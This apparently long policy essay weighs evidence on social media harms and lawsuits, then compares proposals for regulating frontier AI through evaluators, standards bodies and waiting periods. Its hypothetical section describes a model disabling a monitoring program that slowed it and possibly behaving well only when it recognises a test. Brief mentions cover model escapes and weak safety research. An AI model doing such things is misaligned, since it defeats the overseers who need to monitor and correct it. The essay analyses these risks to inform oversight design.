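Lead clearly causes physical damage. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so it is a better test of what to do while the evidence is uncertain.

In 2019 researchers at Facebook, now called Meta, summarised a survey on an internal slide with the words "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked the slide and other documents, which the Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2021. She told the Senate on 5 October that executives were hiding research about the company's products, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower tells Congress that Facebook products harm kids and democracy* (2021).

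The slide was weaker evidence than it seemed. Meta's official reply, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), points out that the figure covered only girls who already reported problems with body image. Of those, 22 per cent said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 per cent said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more girls said it helped than said it hurt. Meta had an interest in this reading, but NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) also found the data weak. The one-in-three figure rested on about 150 girls, and teenagers who have heard that social media is bad for them may blame it for troubles with other causes.

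Meta allegedly had stronger evidence of harm than the well-known findings in Haugen's documents. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, it asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Lawyers for American school districts say Meta then shut the project down, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). One employee worried that keeping quiet about the results would resemble what the tobacco industry did. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, which is possible, since participants knew they had quit Facebook and may have expected to feel better.

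Later experiments point the same way, but the average effects are small.

- Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had people leave Facebook for four weeks before the US elections of 2018. They felt better and became less polarised, but they also knew less about the news.
- Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report on larger experiments from 2020. Six weeks away improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Women under 25 seemed to account for the Instagram effect.
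- May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, combined ten trials with 1,491 participants and found an improvement of 0.25 standard deviations, with a range of 0.10 to 0.41.

An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and one of 0.25 would move them to about the 60th. Sceptics can also cite *Connected but at Risk*, which reports analyses of several large datasets in which digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being.

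A small average change can still affect many people. Suppose 10 per cent of teenagers have serious symptoms, and everyone's mood then worsens by 0.06 standard deviations. If moods follow a bell curve, the share with serious symptoms rises to about 11 per cent, which is roughly 110,000 more people in a country with ten million teenagers. Averages can also hide differences between ages. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, a study that followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne, found the greatest risks at ages 12 and 13. It could not rule out that unhappiness leads children to spend more time online.

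Experiments in which one person quits may also miss the main problem, which is that people who leave alone lose touch with friends. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month while other students stayed. But on average the students would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave, so their continued use was poor evidence that they were glad TikTok existed.

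### Courts and age limits

The US Congress passed no comprehensive law on social media, although at least 20 states passed laws about children's use in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Meta, Google hit with $6M verdict over dangerous designs for kids*. Courts acted sooner than Congress, once lawyers got around Section 230 by suing over how the companies had designed their apps rather than what users had posted.

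In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that it was the first jury to treat social media apps as defective products. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators. Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

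In August Meta settled with 47 states for up to $17 billion over ten years. The maximum, $1.7 billion a year, would be less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The changes to its products may matter more. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. and an independent auditor with wide access to information. Only a parent can lift the two time restrictions.

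Meta also bargained for its rivals to follow. About 30 per cent of the settlement money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar features and paying as well, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). If they join, the default daily limit drops to one hour. These terms fit the models of firms in a race.

The lawsuits relied heavily on Meta's own research, so other companies may conclude that it is safer not to study their products. A legal duty to test products, or to let outsiders test them, would remove that incentive.

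Other governments chose age limits. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. *Early days, early insights*, from the country's internet regulator, eSafety, follows more than 4,000 children. In the first three months, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52 to 42 per cent, but the share using at least one restricted platform fell only from 86 to 81 per cent. Around half of those who kept accounts said nobody had checked their age. Parents also became less aware of what their children were doing. By December 2026, Meta had removed more than 1.5 million Australian accounts, according to Reuters' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*.

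In October 2026, more than 60 countries were exploring age restrictions on social media, but only seven had bans in place (Perrino's *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (2026)). Malaysia postponed its ban after companies declined to comply. Türkiye's ban took effect on 1 November and requires platforms to confirm ages through a government website, which gives them a user's age group but not their name (Legal 500's *Türkiye's New Age Verification Regime For Social Media Is Now In Force* (2026)).

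Governments could have tried the milder of these controls much earlier, without settling the scientific argument. Meta's slide was seven years old when the company agreed to its time limits. A night-time block that parents can lift does little harm even if the sceptics are right about mental health. A full ban does more harm, because many teenagers depend on social media for their friendships. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes this dependence and describes the known association between social media and mental health as small.

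### Which harms competition corrects

Competition works best on harms that appear quickly, are easy to see and fall on the buyer. Engine knock was such a harm, and General Motors found a cure for it by adding lead to petrol. The harm from the lead appeared slowly, was hard to see and fell on everyone who breathed the fumes, including drivers.

| Harm | When it appeared | Who bore it | What happened |
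|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | At once | Email users | Providers competed to filter it |
| False posts about Zeran | Within a day | A bystander | AOL removed posts, but new ones followed and his lawsuit failed |
| Lead from petrol | Over years | Everyone, especially children | Regulators acted after about 50 years |
| Effects of social media on teenagers | Over months or years, and disputed | Users who could not easily leave alone | Courts and legislatures acted about five years after the leak |

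Each missing feature calls for a different remedy. The harm to Zeran was quick and obvious, so a right to sue could have given AOL a reason to act. The same right would have done little for a child with lead in her blood, who could not have known she was injured or which refinery to blame. Students who want to leave TikTok together need a way to coordinate, which neither liability nor more information provides.

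Many chatbot faults resemble spam, and voice cloning resembles the posts about Zeran. A gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI would most resemble the harm from lead. If everyone came to rely on AI at about the same time, researchers would also lose their comparison group, as Patterson's generation did.

The features that hide a harm from customers also hide it from a panel that meets for seven months, so experts should not automatically decide whatever markets get wrong. The 1926 committee had nobody to keep measuring lead in people's blood for decades using money that did not come from selling petrol. An assessing panel could do this, but it would need permanent funding and the right to reopen old questions.

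### How far to trust these histories

People who argue from history choose examples that suit their side. Defenders of markets cite the internet, while defenders of regulation cite thalidomide and lead. Few people write histories of products that turned out fine without anyone's approval. Researchers have worried in turn about the effects of radio, television and video games on children, and the psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that the findings were "mostly null".

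The choice of comparison can decide an argument before anyone looks at the evidence. In 2021, senators compared Facebook to tobacco companies. Vicky Rideout, who studies young people's use of media, called the comparison "a useless distraction" because the evidence that social media causes harm was much weaker and because social media, unlike cigarettes, can also benefit users.

Even a random sample of three technologies would prove little. If 63 per cent of early releases went badly, all three would still turn out well about 5 per cent of the time. Three good outcomes therefore cannot rule out a high failure rate, and three bad ones would likewise be possible with a low rate.

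We also can't observe what the other institution would have done. An approving body in 1926 would probably have consulted the same kind of scientists and approved leaded petrol. It could have required manufacturers to keep testing people's health, as American law later did with drugs, but we can only guess whether it would have. Age limits on social media may eventually provide better evidence, because countries are adopting them at different times and researchers can compare children before and after each change. Australia began collecting data before its law took effect, which governments rarely do.

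AI also changes faster than any of the three technologies did. Seven years passed between Meta's slide and its settlement. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, the slower of METR's estimates, it would double 12 times in that period. A court that took as long to judge a chatbot would be ruling on a product that hardly anyone still used. The ruling could still influence later products if they had similar faults.

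Phasing out a faulty model could also be harder than phasing out lead if people have downloaded its weights. Cars burn their fuel, so exposure to lead began to fall soon after refiners changed the recipe, but people can keep using a downloaded model indefinitely. However, public weights let outsiders study the model without the developer's permission, an advantage that neither leaded petrol's defenders nor Meta offered. Outsiders may therefore find a fault years sooner than the public learned of Meta's research.

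## Arrangements that combine public authority with competition

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for an outside body to oversee companies like theirs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that all three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, and that none wanted a broad crackdown on AI. Companies would keep competing, but an outside body would have a say over the most capable models.

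### Three models for a regulator

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei bases his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Outsiders would test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei accepts Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to decide well. He says this is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, but that the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules to target them.

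In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, Hassabis preferred a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. The industry would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford top engineers and enough computing power for large tests. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown, whereas rival companies that arranged one among themselves would risk breaking competition law.

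Altman said in February that the world may need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. In July he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and share AI with countries and companies that follow the rules, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports.

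| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | A federal agency, perhaps with licensed private testers | A mostly independent board under federal oversight | Governments, technical experts and others, led by the US |
| Who would pay | Companies could pay the outside evaluators | Mostly the industry | Member governments, if it followed the IAEA |
| What brings a developer under it | The computing power used in training | A model's scores on regularly updated benchmarks | Wanting access to frontier models and markets |
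| Main power | Blocking or reversing a release from the start | Voluntary review, then a compulsory pass | Certifying members and withholding access from others |

A power to block releases addresses harm to people who are not a company's customers. Officials would still fear blame more than delay, but Amodei would limit the power to four dangers. That helps, because an official could not use it to hold back a medical assistant whose occasional mistakes make the news.

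Hassabis's plan would help with the shortage of public experts. Benchmarks are also a better measure than computing power, which goes out of date quickly. But the body would still depend on money from the companies it judges. FINRA, which is also funded by its industry, found in a 2009 review that it had missed several warnings about Allen Stanford, whose bank sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, had suspected Stanford since 1997 and did no better, so industry funding was probably not the main reason for FINRA's failure.

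Of the plans, Altman's forum most directly addresses the problem that a national regulator can slow only its own country's companies. The IAEA's history shows how hard this is to solve. Before 1991, its inspectors in Iraq visited the sites the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Inspectors could probably count the chips in large data centres, but they would struggle to track copies of a model. Losing access to American models is also a weak threat when Chinese models trail them by only about seven months.

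### What became of the plans

Amodei's plan went through two more versions. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework along with the June essay. The framework covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about serious security incidents within 15 days.

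In October, reporters learned that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill with a much narrower power to block. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion of damage, or of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so.

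These limits would prevent another order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June, but they would also make it hard to act on early evidence. For example, GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research posed no imminent threat to anyone's life, but it could weaken the research that prevents later disasters.

Amodei's essay of 30 November went well beyond the October draft. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an agency would set capability thresholds and list the safeguards a company needs before crossing each one. The agency could block training or internal use as well as release, without having to show that harm was imminent. This resembles the theorists' speed limit that rises with the evidence. Amodei suggested giving the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government unit that already tests frontier models but cannot restrict them.

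The November plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. There would likely be exceptions for safety and security work. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear chain reaction from running away.

To see why the comparison fits, suppose the next model needs 120 days of research at the present speed, and that using the newest model for research multiplies that speed.

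| Research speed with the newest model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 60 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12 days | 66 days | 93 days |

A 60-day wait makes research take 50% longer when AI doubles its speed, and more than five times as long when AI makes it ten times faster. The rule therefore has the most effect in the situation Amodei fears, where each model quickly builds a stronger one.

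A company could weaken the rule by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, so none counts as significantly more capable. The exception for safety work is another gap, because teaching a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful for everything else. Someone inside the company would have to check how staff used the model.

Hassabis hoped his standards body would be operating by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. In September the companies and the White House instead signed the voluntary accord on what it calls super intelligence. It adopts part of his idea, since each company promises to work with an external auditor or evaluator. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The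 companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves.

Altman took his idea to heads of government in June, when he was the first chief executive to speak at a lunch during the G7 summit of large democracies (Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*). An OpenAI official said afterwards that countries and businesses were uniting behind it. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman again argued for shared limits, this time on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans. Under their proposal, companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

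By early December Congress had passed none of this. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders had joined calls for a bill, though the White House might not welcome one.

### Letting private regulators compete

All three plans rely on one body to choose the tests, so everyone could miss a danger that body overlooks. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that the government instead set the outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would check the regulators' results and could take away their licences.

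Suppose the government decides that an AI agent may attack a system it was told to leave alone in at most one of every 10,000 tasks. One private regulator might test agents in simulated companies, while another might study a model's internal activity for signs of deception. A regulator that invents a cheaper or faster method wins customers, an incentive that a government office may lack. In England, a public board similarly oversees several approved regulators of lawyers, and some firms can choose between them.

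The scheme uses competition to find methods and public authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hayek's argument supports that division, because legislators know what voters will tolerate but seldom know how to test an AI agent.

This arrangement works less well for rare disasters, because the government must be able to tell whether a regulator is meeting its target. Confirming a failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, it takes about three million, assuming the trials resemble real use. No number of ordinary trials would show that a model will never help to start a pandemic, so the government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results.

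Variety among regulators also protects people less than it seems to. Five regulators may have five sets of tests, but each model undergoes only the set its developer has paid for. A regulator that discovers a new kind of fault has a commercial reason to keep its test for that fault to itself. The government could require regulators to share the faults they find while letting them keep their methods private.

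The market for private regulators would also have very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. A private regulator that earned a third of its income from one developer could hardly afford to lose that customer. The paper suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

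### Paying regulators to look hard

If developers can choose their regulator, they could compete to find the most lenient one. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, examines how a government might prevent this. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies.

Bova and colleagues warn that paying regulators a bounty for each dangerous practice they catch can fail, because companies learn to match their behaviour to their regulator's effort. Such a company behaves well under a thorough regulator, which then has nothing to catch, and takes risks under a careless one, which doesn't notice them. Neither regulator earns a bounty, and the thorough one has spent more money.

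They recommend what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays every regulator, except when it finds that a regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Suppose thorough testing costs $3 million more than careless testing, the payment is $10 million, and the government discovers a missed danger with probability d. These numbers are invented. With a company that adapts to its regulator, a thorough regulator keeps $7 million, and a careless one can expect 10(1 − d) million. Being thorough pays when

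7 > 10(1 − d),

which means that d must be above 30 per cent. If the government raised the payment to $30 million, d would only have to exceed 10 per cent.

The government therefore still needs its own experts, but it can check a sample of the regulators' work instead of testing every model. If most companies were careful regardless of what their regulator did, careless regulators would keep getting paid too, and standards could slip until some company took advantage.

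Evidence from another industry suggests that how evaluators are chosen and paid can matter a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when actual pollution was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

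The experiment is a reason to doubt the safeguard in Anthropic's October draft, which lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants the company to hire it again. Anthropic's June framework had a better answer. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that the framework proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop "evaluator shopping". A levy on developers could fund the evaluators without letting any developer choose who receives the money.

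### Verifiers in current bills

Several bills would use outside evaluators or give the government power to act on evaluators' findings. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft AI bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

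Small choices in such bills decide how much they achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised one framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. A government hostile to the law could therefore undo it by cutting CAISI's budget so that it misses deadlines. If developers instead had to wait until CAISI finished, the government could hold up a company it disliked.

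Lawmakers can also choose what a developer gets for passing. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, originally offered developers certified by a licensed private body a defence against some injury lawsuits. That would encourage developers to volunteer for certification, but it could also make them less careful. Makers of some medical devices had fewer accidents after they lost a similar defence. Amodei opposes such a defence. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety.

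### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who sees only a finished model cannot know what went wrong while the company was building it. In September Amodei therefore promised to give outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Altman called this "a great idea" the same day and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

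On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, now had such access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

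OpenAI's arrangement brings in more points of view, so the evaluators are less likely to share one blind spot. But nobody may be looking for a fault that falls outside every agreed scope. Six people from one organisation with wide access are better placed to follow an unexpected clue, as METR's investigators did when they worked out what the agents in the Hugging Face attack were after.

Mowshowitz welcomes both arrangements but thinks they fall short of the access that the companies promised. He argues that even a well-meaning company has trade secrets, which make full access expensive and annoying to provide. A company can also interpret confidentiality broadly. Exactly how a model escaped its restrictions may be both the detail that rivals most need to check their own models and the one that a company has the best excuse to remove.

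Embedded evaluators weaken the developer's control over what outsiders know, but they cannot stop the developer from going ahead or change what it gains by doing so. Finding problems does not ensure that they are fixed, even when supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings about its safety, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded that its staff had found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough.

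### One fault under two arrangements

Suppose a company's staff use an unreleased model to write software. On 1 March an engineer notices that the model has switched off a monitoring program that was slowing it down. The company plans to release the model on 1 July.

Under the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan, the fault might go like this:

1. In March the engineer turns the monitoring back on and records a minor bug. The standards body knows nothing about it, and staff keep using the model.
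2. On 1 June the company submits the model for its 30-day review.
3. The testers look for attempts to get round safeguards. If the model does not realise that it is in a test, they find the fault by mid-June.
4. The model fails, so the company cannot release it. The body then tests the other companies' models for the same fault.

Customers are safe, and rivals learn of the fault quickly. But for three and a half months the company has used a model that disables its own monitoring. If the model recognises the test and behaves well during it, it also goes on sale.

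Now suppose that the company has an embedded evaluator instead, and that Anthropic's October draft is law:

1. In the first week of March the evaluator reads the engineer's bug report and asks for the model's records.
2. By late March the evaluator has found the same behaviour in dozens of sessions and tells the company's managers. They may well fix it at once.
3. If they think the fault is minor, the evaluator can publish a report, and the company can redact details of its monitoring.
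4. The draft requires registered evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. Nobody can show that a disabled monitoring program is about to kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, so no judge suspends the model.

The embedded evaluator recognises the pitfall more than two months before the standards body would, but the company can keep using the model. Amodei's November plan would partly address this. The evaluator could tell an agency that a highly capable model lacked working monitoring, and the agency could stop the company from using the model internally for that reason alone. This would work only if the agency had already written a suitable rule and had staff who understood the report.

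### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he argues that testing and audits are fixed costs that a big developer can spread over a single family of models, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He had earlier compared such a regulator to the DMV, the American driving licence office known for its queues. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic Freedom Bunker article, quotes him as saying that models would wait in line for their tests and that China would win.

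Whether Sacks is right depends mostly on how many models the rules cover. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and each review takes 30 days. On average the regulator would have two or three reviews under way, so a staff able to handle four at once would keep queues short. If the rules also covered 3,000 custom models a year, about 250 reviews would be under way at any time, and the queue Sacks describes would be hard to avoid.

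Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air disputes this, saying that sample legislation from Anthropic calls a model "frontier" if its training took 10^25 calculations, while today's frontier models take about 10^27, a hundred times as many. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. The June framework also tests revenue and research spending, which would exempt a small company that crossed the computing threshold. If a final law left out those tests, the critic would have a strong case, which would get stronger as computing became cheaper.

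The waiting period is harder to explain as protection from small rivals. It applies only to a company with a significantly more capable new model, and it most burdens whichever company could have used that model soonest. Anthropic, with the strongest public models in late 2026, would often be that company, so the rule looks more like relief from competitive pressure than a barrier to start-ups.

Developers who publish their models' weights have a more serious complaint, because a cautious regulator would demand much more evidence before approving a release that nobody can recall. That burden follows from the risk, but it falls on the developers who let outsiders study a model freely. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier and put open-source representatives on the board, which would protect most of these developers for now.

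Exempting smaller models leaves some danger. Safety advocates reply to Sacks that people can download small models and customise them until few safeguards remain. An American regulator could stop domestic companies from selling such a model, but it could do little about copies from abroad. Email filters, software repairs and controls on dangerous biological materials would protect people better against models that no regulator can reach.

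Hot Air raises a different worry about capture, arguing that people who work in AI safety share funders, friends and a social movement with Anthropic, so outside auditors would be independent only in the legal sense. The article is hostile and does not show that any evaluator has softened a finding. But such ties can bias people without their noticing, and few people are qualified to do evaluations. The government could rotate evaluators between companies, as bank regulators do with examiners, and recruit some from fields such as aviation and computer security.

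Other critics think the plans would restrain the companies too little. Mowshowitz writes that he cannot see how a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would not depend on a company's description of its own risks, but it would still need many of the same evaluators to measure how powerful a model is and to look for secret training.
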